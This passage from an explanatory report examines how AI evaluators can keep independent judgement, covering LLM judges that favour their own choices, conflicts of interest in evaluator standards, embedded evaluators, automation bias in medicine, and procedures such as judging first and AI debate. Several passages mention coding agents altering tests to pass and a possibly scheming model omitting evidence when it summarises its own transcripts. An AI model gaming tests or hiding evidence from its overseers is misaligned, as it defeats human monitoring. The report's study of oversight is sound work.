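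### When a search engine is scored by a model like its own

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, have a similar dispute about evaluation. To compare two search engines, they need to know which documents are relevant to each query. Traditionally, people read and labelled the documents. Language models can now produce the labels cheaply, but many search systems also use a language model to decide which documents to return.

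Suppose a system has a language model choose ten documents for a query, and a careful person would consider six of them relevant. If the same model then labels the ten, it will probably call them all relevant, because that is why it chose them. The system scores 100 percent instead of 60. A rival that works differently returns ten documents, eight of them relevant, but the model labels only seven of those relevant, so the rival scores 70 percent and ranks second despite being better. Self-preference in AI judges has the same effect, but here the model only has to apply the same idea of relevance twice, without needing to recognise its own writing.

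*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* claims that almost everyone who builds with language models now accepts that a simple AI judge is a poor measure because of this circularity. How people should take part is still disputed. In one common arrangement, the model scores each output and a person corrects the scores she disagrees with. The article objects that people who see the machine's answer first will be anchored to it. It cites an experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which seeing the system's answer first usually led people to agree with it, even when it was wrong. Dietz and colleagues call this the "Rubber-Stamp Effect".

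Developers often use the corrected scores as examples to improve the judge, which can then learn to repeat its own mistakes that a person approved. The labels that inflated GPT-4's score in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues could have this effect if a developer used them for training.

The alternative is to have people label examples before they see any machine score. This removes the anchoring, but the article acknowledges that the labels are still poor. People find it hard to express the quality of a long answer as a single number, and two people may interpret the same instructions differently. Shankar and colleagues also found that people change their criteria as they go, partly because of the outputs they see. The article calls such labelling a waste of expertise, except perhaps for highly paid assessors such as those the US standards institute NIST hires for its TREC search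 evaluations.

Defenders of AI-made labels can use these admissions. If human labels are inconsistent, some disagreements between a model and a person will be the person's mistakes, and a consistent model might be the better judge. However, a model that labels its own choices favours systems that resemble it, and labelling more documents won't reduce that bias. A tired labeller who marks some documents wrongly makes the scores less precise, but she has no particular reason to favour one search engine. Human labellers do have systematic biases too, so researchers still have to check whether those biases favour some systems over others.

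The article proposes that people decide which pieces of information a good answer must contain, called "nuggets", and that a language model search large numbers of answers for them. The idea is over twenty years old, but with language models the searching takes little effort. In the case of the coding agent, an evaluator might decide that any edit to a test file matters and have the assistant find every such edit. She would have framed the question herself, but she would still miss kinds of misconduct that nobody had thought to list.

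The article reports no figures on how many errors this method catches. It also describes plans to help people write nuggets, and to show them answers in which a model has already marked the nuggets found so far. This saves rereading, but it could bring back some of the anchoring the article aims to avoid, because people will pay more attention to the marked passages.

### What technical standards require people to check

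Technical guidance for evaluators is mostly about whether a test works. The *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), requires people who write tests for AI agents to show that either a leading AI model or a human can complete at least one sample of the test. A model's success shows that the task is possible, but not that the test measures what its author intended.

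The standard also tells test developers to run their tests on a leading model and manually check the logs for faults in the connection to the model or in its tools that could make it perform worse than it should. But a person looking for broken tools may easily miss an agent that used working tools to alter a test. Separate guidance on UK AISI's website recommends quality checks, such as analysing transcripts, both when evaluators design a test and when they have the results, even if resources are limited.

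*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED), advises evaluators to explain why they developed an evaluation, what it is meant to reveal, and in what contexts its results apply. This helps readers judge whether the design, measures and data suit the purpose. An AI assistant may have influenced any of these choices, so an explanation that names only the human evaluators could omit information readers need.

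The Frontier Model Forum lists three main functions of outside assessments, including confirmation and robustness. Assessors confirm a developer's assessment by checking how the developer carried it out and whether the evidence supports its conclusions. They test its robustness by applying their own method. A separate method is a stronger check on mistakes in the developer's method, but the check is weaker if the assessors use the developer's model to read the results.

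### Rules about money, jobs and ownership

Rules on evaluators' independence have developed mainly around ties between organisations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators "depend on company goodwill" and most have only the access available to the public. It proposes that their access and finances should be secure whatever they find.

The main voluntary standard is AEF-1, issued by the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations that includes METR. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) attributes AEF-1 to Stosz, Elmgren, Foster and colleagues, and dates version 1 to December 2025. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. The system's provider must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially. Evaluators must disclose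 potential conflicts of interest, and a checklist covers whether any staff involved also work for the provider or its direct competitors.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the forum's members are too closely tied to the AI industry to count as independent. He describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities, charities that fund evaluators, and staff who move between all of them. He suggests that people would not readily trust a body that monitored oil companies if it had similar ties to BP and Shell. After publication, people involved in the forum contacted him and pointed him to AEF-1.

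He was not persuaded. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard is full of gaps that ordinary conflict-of-interest policies closed long ago:

- The employment question covers only people who work for the provider or a competitor at the same time. It misses someone who left last month, recently worked there as a consultant, or is discussing a job. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about the previous 48 months.
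- The rule against control applies to the provider but not to its competitors. Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI later chose Goodfire to assess its models. If Anthropic still holds the shares, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose them but doesn't bar the arrangement.
- An evaluator who hopes for access to future models has a reason to be gentle with the present one, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't deal with this.

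He also objects to its treatment of family ties and of donors who hold stakes in AI companies.

Bak-Coleman's point about employment is convincing as a criticism of the checklist. In one of his examples, METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment although one of its evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. His source for the talks is METR's own disclosures page, so METR had told its readers about the conflict, but the yes-or-no question did not capture it.

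METR's report on the Hugging Face incident supports his point about future access. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and METR says this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. METR stands by its substantive claims, but being honest about the pressure does not remove it.

Supporters of AEF-1 could also answer Bak-Coleman that few people have the necessary skills and no ties to AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, argues this in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. He expects that people with enough expertise will usually have had some contact with the companies during their careers. That is a good reason to allow some ties, but it doesn't justify leaving recent jobs or pending offers off the checklist.

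Neither side of this argument discusses AI tools. The AEF-1 provisions that Bak-Coleman quotes concern control, ownership, employment and disclosure. An evaluator with no financial or personal ties to the industry could satisfy them and still let the evaluated system summarise its own transcripts. The duty to disclose conflicts might be stretched to cover this, but evaluators would probably take it to mean personal and financial conflicts.

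METR's own policy has a broader test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details of a conflict of interest would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The policy is about METR's staff, but the same test makes sense for an AI assistant. Many readers would trust a report somewhat less if they learned that the model under investigation had done most of the reading. METR disclosed the model's role and explained why it mattered.

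Bak-Coleman's first article shows that someone can care deeply about one kind of independence and still depend on an assistant. He used AI extensively to make his chart of the ties between evaluators, charities and companies, as he says in a footnote that asks readers to report mistakes. His use of AI doesn't weaken the argument about money. Readers can check the ties in the chart against its linked sources, but this won't reveal any ties the AI left out.

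### How much time evaluators get

AEF-1's guidance on evaluation time could affect how much evaluators depend on AI, though it doesn't mention that dependence. According to NPR, the standard states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five days to evaluate the Astra model before its public release. It reduced the scope of its work and ultimately got four days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, says evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

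With so little time, evaluators have to test less or delegate more. METR's first visit to OpenAI lasted about two days, and much of what its assistants got wrong was discovered later. A rule guaranteeing more time would help evaluators check samples by hand, but it wouldn't be enough for a case with 1,300 long transcripts. In 20 business days, three people could together read about ten transcripts of a million tokens each.

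Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, blames the short deadlines on the companies, which he says "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be. The EU's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it, NPR reports.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

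Developers have begun to give some evaluators much deeper access. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for a period, much as nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants. In the autumn of 2026 the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord of voluntary steps, one of which was to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. An evaluator from outside the company can meet that condition even while using the company's model to do the reading.

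The accord also leaves room for business ties. In September, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would provide embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict.

In November 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on the conditions embedded evaluators should work under. In it, the forum says the companies should rely on evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman aimed his first article at this phrase because he doubts that the forum's own members would qualify. The phrase could cover an evaluator's tools as well as her finances, but the debate that followed has been about money and careers.

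*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that an agreement with a developer include terms on access, security, legal protection, and the evaluator's independence and conflicts of interest. It suggests rotating evaluators so that they don't become too familiar with a company, and warns that a developer with too much control over the evaluators' notes and records could undermine the assessment. It also lists precautions a developer might want, such as having evaluators work on computers that the company manages.

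That last precaution may decide which assistant an evaluator can use. A company has good reason to keep confidential transcripts on its network, but an evaluator who can't send them to another developer's model has to use the company's own, install a separate model inside the network, or read them without help. Security rules can therefore unintentionally tie the assistant as closely as possible to the system being evaluated.

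OpenAI's first agreements show how this might happen. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed with METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce in November 2026. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this. OpenAI promises access to models, training data, monitoring systems and staff, "alongside the tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing".

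The terms protect Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect what readers can judge. Apollo can publish something it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. These terms control what Apollo may report, but an AI assistant influences what Apollo notices in the first place.

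Apollo's subject makes the choice of assistant especially important. If an OpenAI model were inclined to work against its developers and also summarised the evidence, it would have a motive and an opportunity to leave things out. Even without that motive, it might share the evaluated model's idea of normal behaviour, as Sol seems to have done in METR's investigation. Using a model from another developer would reduce both risks, though the studies of shared errors suggest that it wouldn't remove the second.

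### Independence and who supplies the means

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) argues that independence depends on the whole arrangement, not just the evaluator, including who controls the computing power, data, funding and access to models. It examines Kenya's part in a joint exercise on testing AI agents. Kenya's access came through the exercise, and the public record doesn't show how long that access lasted or whether it could be renewed. The paper proposes giving every participant computing power and access directly, and considers whether participants can publish, replicate and continue the work afterwards.

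In its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls outside evaluators crucial to the trusted adoption of advanced AI. If members have to rely on others for the means to evaluate AI, they can check only what those providers allow.

The same questions apply to METR's investigation. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it received free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 by METR's estimate. OpenAI also raised the investigators' usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. METR was grateful, since it couldn't have analysed so much material otherwise. This gave the investigators a much fuller picture of the incident, but OpenAI supplied the transcripts, the model used to analyse them and the computing power.

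Someone who wanted to repeat the analysis with an unrelated assistant would need OpenAI's permission to use the transcripts and money to process them. Organisational independence can therefore help evaluators address shared errors. An evaluator with her own funding and secure access can choose a different assistant or pay people to read a sample without one. An evaluator who relies on the developer for both may have to accept the assistant she is offered.

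## Field studies and surveys from medicine, peer review and office work

Doctors, peer reviewers and software developers now use AI assistants in real work, where a mistake can harm a patient or keep an author's paper from being published. Because these people have professional training and some researchers have followed them for months, studies of them can answer questions that an hour-long experiment with crowdworkers can't, such as whether expertise protects people from an assistant's mistakes and whether long use weakens their own ability.

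Most of these people are not judging an AI system, however, so their assistant has no common origin with what they judge. Medical studies can show how a doctor comes to share an assistant's errors, but not how often an assistant misses a fault because the AI system being judged has the same blind spot.

### Radiologists who saw planted errors

Radiologists rate how suspicious a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, looks on a standard scale called BI-RADS. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had in fact simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

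| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were less confident in their own ratings and the most likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*.

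These figures probably exaggerate the harm because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones, and right suggestions may have raised the radiologists' scores. Suppose very experienced radiologists would have rated 65 percent of the mammograms correctly with no suggestion. Wrong suggestions would then have lowered their score by about 20 points, not the 37 in the table. To measure over-reliance, researchers also need to know how people do on the same images without help.

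*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared how nine readers assessed brain scans with and without AI. They looked for aneurysms, bulges in the wall of an artery. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63 percent of these scans as unremarkable without the AI and 23 percent with it. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60 to 47 percent, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63 percent. Each group supplied only 30 readings with the AI and 30 without.

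The experts may have resisted these errors because a mark on a scan shows them exactly what to check. METR's investigators found that false alarms are easier to catch than omissions, so this result doesn't show how well experts notice what an assistant has left unmarked.

### Peer reviewers who start from an AI's critique

Peer review is closer to AI evaluation, because reviewers judge long texts and often have no answer key. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, point out that nobody can reliably establish a paper's novelty or importance by the time a decision is due. They cite Russo and colleagues (2025), who used data on reviews from 2018 to 2024 for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and concluded that AI-assisted reviews were widespread and raised papers' scores and acceptance rates. If so, assisted reviewers may err in the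 same direction, and averaging their scores won't remove that bias. But without an answer key, we can't rule out that the higher scores are the better ones.

An assistant can also comment on a review after a person has written it. Thakkar and colleagues deployed such a system at ICLR 2025 and ran a randomised study of about 20,000 reviews. The system pointed out vague comments, misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks. Wang and colleagues say the deployment demonstrates that AI feedback can work within a real conference. Reviewers see the feedback after forming their own view of the paper, so it is less likely to anchor them than a finished critique would be. A more specific and courteous review may still recommend the wrong decision.

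Wang and colleagues tried the opposite order in a small feasibility study. ChatGPT 5.1 wrote a detailed critique, without a score, of a paper that ICLR had rejected in 2025. The paper was about how people get safety-trained language models to misbehave over the course of a conversation. Four researchers then each read the critique and scored the paper, which they could also consult. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the four original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The acceptance threshold on ICLR's scale falls between 5 and 6.

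A chair who saw only the new scores might think four reviewers had independently judged the paper borderline. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared critique may have anchored the reviewers by listing so many strengths and weaknesses. Two of the four never opened the paper, so the critique was their only evidence about it.

The case can illustrate anchoring but can't demonstrate it, because no comparison group of four new reviewers read the paper without AI. Wang and colleagues chose this paper partly because its reviewers had disagreed so much, so four new reviewers would probably have disagreed less even without an AI. The original scores also date from after the authors had replied to the reviews, a step the feasibility study left out.

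All four researchers said the task was easier than an ordinary review, and three thought the procedure improved their work. The fourth, who had read the paper, thought the procedure made the work worse and worried that the critique might be biased. These are opinions, and nobody measured the quality of the work. When Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT score the paper from its own critique, it gave an 8 and reported no faults in the critique, so the researchers had at least not adopted its score.

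### Unaided colonoscopy before and after AI

The radiologists and reviewers could see an AI's opinion as they worked, but long use of AI might also affect what people can do without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

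Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. A randomised schedule set which days the system was on, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

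The unaided detection rate fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the association remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. On days with the AI, the rate was 25.3 percent.

In the later months, doctors found adenomas more often with the AI than without it. They had done slightly better before they had any AI, though the difference between 28.4 percent then and 25.3 percent with AI could be due to chance. Data from the later months alone would therefore suggest that the AI helped. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that randomised trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI in this way, because the doctors in the unaided group often use it on other days. A test of AI evaluators could have the same problem. If the people who work unaided in the test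 use assistants every day in their jobs, their results may be a poor guide to what unaided evaluators can do.

### Other explanations for the Polish result

The schedule randomised only the days after the AI arrived, so it can't rule out the effects of other changes between the autumn before and the winter after. There was at least one large change. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the doctors may have been more tired or hurried.

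The patients' median age also fell from 62 to 59, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The statistical adjustment accounts for this only roughly, because it divides patients into two groups, under 60 and 60 or over. The researchers didn't know why more than a third of the patients had been referred.

Chance may have contributed as well. Detection rates fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The figures for male and female doctors fit this explanation. The 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a fall small enough to be chance, while the five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall rate would have fallen only to about 26.4 percent,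 so these five doctors account for roughly two thirds of the decline.

The doctors might also have changed how they worked without losing any skill. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, call this skill reallocation. When an AI reliably watches for growths, a doctor may put less effort into spotting them and more into making sure the camera reaches every part of the bowel. They argue that this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. This condition is hard for AI evaluators to meet, because the ability they would stop exercising is the one they need to catch the assistant's omissions.

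Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori reply in the same exchange of letters that their study generates hypotheses and is not definitive, and they call for rigorous trials. The study gives good reason to look for a loss of skill but doesn't establish one.

### A trial that found no lasting change

Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, also took part in a Norwegian trial that had a different result. The trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. The Polish study used a different measure, so the detection rates in the two countries aren't directly comparable.

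| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegians found more polyps while they had the AI. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after having the AI than before.

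Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they did their unaided examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped altogether. They suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If they are right, an evaluator who uses an assistant for most of her work may perform worst when she checks an occasional transcript without it.

The Norwegian result is also less reassuring than it looks. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues think that some may have been reluctant to use it. If they never relied on it, removing it would have little effect. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the trial, so ordinary progress could have hidden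 a loss. Some of them performed few examinations after the AI was removed, in one case only 14.

Pedersen and colleagues report that a Japanese group led by Okumura also found no decline in unaided detection after AI arrived. Doctors who had always found many adenomas even improved faster. But the Japanese study lasted three years, long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons.

Trainees who use AI may never acquire a skill that older doctors could lose. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combines five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and finds that AI helped trainees and other less experienced doctors detect more adenomas. It doesn't establish whether they become better at working alone, which its authors call the priority question for research. Similarly, someone who learns to evaluate AI by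 reading assistants' summaries might do well with an assistant but never learn to follow a transcript.

### What people who supervise AI agents report

The evidence from office work consists more of reports than of measurements. Mitchell and colleagues collect many of these reports to support their claim that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. The idea goes back to 1983, when Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they have to take over.

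Some developers who supervise coding agents find the work mind-numbing and say they mostly "babysit the outputs". Mitchell and colleagues also cite Dhanorkar and colleagues, who found that experienced developers become mentally distant from the code they have to review. These developers often treated an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests, so they would miss any tests that had been altered.

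Reports like these are useful for learning where people have stopped looking, but they are weak evidence of lost ability. Someone who says she thinks less about her code may have sensibly handed over routine work, or may be bored. People can also fail to notice a loss. Mitchell and colleagues describe a study of conversations with the AI model Claude in which users' beliefs or actions became less in touch with reality, yet the users rated those conversations favourably. If surveyed, these users would probably not have said that the assistant had impaired their judgement.

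Researchers have made some direct measurements, but not all of them test how well people work without AI. In one study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced connectivity between parts of the brain. This might mean they were thinking less while they had help, but it doesn't show that they would write or judge essays worse without it.

### Telling lost skill from reduced effort

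The evidence for reduced effort is stronger than the evidence for lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI. They also cite one by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people reading mammograms detected less when they merely expected AI support. These readers can't have lost their skill just by expecting support, so they must have looked less carefully or in a different way.

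Attention can change within a day. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* covers 1,700 colonoscopies at a hospital in Montreal. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 49.9 percent of their first three examinations of the day but in only 39.9 percent of later ones. Without AI, the rate stayed at about 40 percent all day. The researchers think that repeated alerts tired the doctors. Whatever the cause, a change in lasting skill would not explain a benefit that fades during the day and returns the next morning.

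*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the colonoscopy studies of skill loss inconsistent. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori also point to aviation, where heavy use of automation has weakened pilots' manual flying. Evaluators could plausibly lose skill in the same way, but these studies don't indicate how much or how soon.

An evaluator who has merely become less careful could still do a proper check given time and a reason to make the effort, but one who has lost the skill would fail however hard she tried. Her employer might not find out until it needed that skill.

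A trial could separate the two as follows:

1. Assign professionals at random to work with or without an assistant for several months. Because both groups go through the same period, changes in workload or in the cases they handle won't be mistaken for effects of the assistant.
2. Before and after, test everyone without the assistant on recorded cases whose faults are known. Detection rates in ordinary practice don't reveal how many faults people missed.
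3. In the later test, give a random half of each group ordinary conditions. Give the other half ample time, a reward for each fault found, and a clear statement that no assistant will check their work.
4. Test everyone again after some weeks of working unaided.

If the people who had used the assistant do worse under ordinary conditions but match the others when given time and a reward, they have reduced their effort. If they still do worse, they have probably lost skill or formed habits they can't drop at will. The last test shows whether practice restores what they lost.

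Budzyń and colleagues propose randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for a period with AI and a period without it, in random order. This design needs fewer doctors than a trial with separate groups because each doctor is compared with herself. But if the AI causes a lasting loss of skill, doctors who use it first will carry that loss into their unaided period, a problem that separate groups avoid.

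For AI evaluators, the recorded cases could be agent transcripts, and should include some that the assistant gets wrong. Experts would first establish, without the assistant, which tests the agent altered. The hardest part may be finding a comparison group, because some evaluators would have to spend months reading transcripts without AI while their colleagues used it.

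## Working procedures that protect independent judgement

An organisation that evaluates AI can't wait for such a trial before deciding how its evaluators should work. Meanwhile, it can control when they see an assistant's answer and what form the answer takes. It can also check what the assistant left out and what the evaluators overlooked.

### Judging first and seeing the AI's answer second

To avoid anchoring, an evaluator can read the raw material, record a verdict, and lock it before opening the assistant's answer. She then either keeps her verdict or adds a second one, with her reason for the change.

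Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this order with 150 people from Spain. Each person read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. They also saw an assessment from what they believed was an AI, which was right in two cases and wrong in the third. One group gave their own judgement before confirming or changing the AI's assessment, and the other group gave theirs afterwards. The table shows the share of each group who were correct on the case the AI got wrong.

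| Group | Own judgement | When confirming or changing the AI's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Judged first | 66.2% | 43.2% |
| Saw the AI first | 36.8% | 34.2% |

People who judged before seeing the AI's answer were much more accurate at first, but they lost most of this lead once they saw it. The remaining gap of nine points could be due to chance. Only 15 of the 76 people who saw the AI's answer first adopted its wrong verdict, although some writers cite the experiment as evidence that people usually agree with an AI they see first. Many people in both groups settled on "medium", which counted as incorrect, and the AI's mistake made people unsure more often than it persuaded them.

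Agudo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 260 people, nine cases and clearer testimony. The AI got three of the cases wrong. On those three, people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment again gave better judgements of their own than people who saw it first. When both groups then confirmed or changed the AI's assessments, about 30 percent of each group got all three cases right.

Judging first may also make people less accurate when the AI is right. In the first experiment, 63 percent of those who saw the AI first judged both of the other cases correctly, compared with 35 percent of those who judged first. There was no significant difference in the second experiment.

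Experts also move towards an AI's answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared pathology experts' estimates with and without AI advice and found that the advice moved their estimates about halfway towards the AI's figure on average. This happened whether the advice was better or worse than the expert's own estimate, and the effect was stronger under time pressure.

Cognitive forcing functions are ways of making people think before they accept an AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several of them by asking 199 people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals. When a simulated AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion with an explanation were right 8 percent of the time. With a forcing function, such as having to decide before seeing the suggestion, people were right 27 percent of the time. People without any AI were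 right 49 percent of the time on the same questions, so forcing functions recovered less than half of the accuracy people lost when the AI was wrong.

These methods don't work everywhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. People may also resist forcing functions, because users often find the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

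The first verdict is therefore more valuable as a record than as protection against later influence. An organisation that keeps both verdicts can see which ones changed and measure how closely the evaluator's unaided errors match the assistant's. It loses most of this benefit if the second verdict replaces the first. Agudo and colleagues suggest that another person or a committee should settle disagreements between the human and the AI.

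The main drawback of judging first is the time it takes, because the first verdict is independent only if the evaluator bases it on the transcript, not on the assistant's summary. Reading the original first also weakens a summary's influence, as Wang and colleagues found with product reviews. When a summary and the reviews conflicted, people who had read the reviews first made judgements closer to the reviews. An evaluator can likewise leave the agent's own final report until she has read what the agent did. Judging first doesn't help with transcripts she hasn't read.

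### Arguments for and against each option

An assistant can list the possible answers, with arguments for and against each, instead of recommending one. The evaluator then compares the answers, checks the evidence and chooses. This should make evaluators less likely to accept a single suggestion without considering alternatives.

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested this with 450 people in Germany who reported illegal posts on a mock social network. Each person saw 12 posts, two of them illegal, and had to choose the legal provision that each illegal post broke. One third had no AI, one third saw one highlighted provision with a short reason, and one third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none highlighted. In both groups with AI, the assistant was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

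When the AI was wrong, 74 percent of people who saw arguments on both sides chose the right provision, compared with 46 percent of those who saw a single recommendation. Sekwenz and colleagues report an odds ratio of 10.96 (95 percent confidence interval 4.35 to 27.65). Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so this ratio doesn't mean that people were right 11 times as often. The two percentages correspond to odds of about 2.8 and 0.85, a ratio of only 3.3.

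The larger figure comes from a statistical model and applies to near misses, where the AI favoured a wrong provision close in meaning to the right one. When the AI favoured a provision unrelated to the post, the model multiplies the odds ratio by 0.07, to about 0.8, which is no clear advantage. People often rejected those suggestions anyway. Near misses are probably more important for an AI evaluator, because "adjusted the test configuration" is a more plausible wrong description of an altered test than "ran out of time".

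The experiment doesn't show that the arguments themselves helped. The assistant that gave arguments on both sides also highlighted no answer, which alone might have reduced over-reliance. The arguments were also unbalanced, because Sekwenz and colleagues gave the wrong provision the stronger support and often gave other provisions only minimal or placeholder text. The main comparison leaves out the people who worked without AI, so it doesn't show whether arguments on both sides were better than no help.

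In Shi and colleagues' experiment, showing raters several candidate answers made them catch fewer of the model's errors, which is a reason for caution. Those answers came with short rationales rather than arguments on both sides, which may explain the difference, but the tasks and models also differed.

When the AI was right, people who saw both sides scored 82.0 percent and those who saw one recommendation scored 86.7 percent, a gap that could be due to chance. If all these percentages held elsewhere, showing a single recommendation would give higher overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 86 percent of the time, but people would still catch fewer of its mistakes. Reading both sides also took longer, a median of 236 seconds per decision compared with 204, and people's written reasons were no better.

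An assistant can only argue from what it has noticed. If it overlooks the altered test, the evaluator will read a fair discussion of whether the agent finished its task efficiently, with no mention of the alteration on either side.

### AI debate

In AI debate, two models defend opposite answers and reply to each other, and a person decides which model has the better case. In the transcript example, one model would argue that the agent reported its work honestly and the other that it did not. Each would have to quote the transcript and say where each quoted line appears. The evaluator would read the disputed lines in the transcript before deciding.

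Debate gives each model a reason to point out what the other leaves out, which a list of arguments doesn't. If the first model doesn't mention the altered test, its opponent can win by finding it. The evaluator then has to check one line instead of searching a million tokens. Debate could therefore help people judge work they couldn't have analysed alone.

Whether it does depends on whether a false case is harder to defend than a true one. That seems likely when one line settles the matter, but less likely when the dispute is about whether an agent meant to deceive, because both models can quote the same line and interpret it differently. Two copies of one model may also both overlook the alteration, because assigning them opposite sides doesn't remove the blind spots they share.

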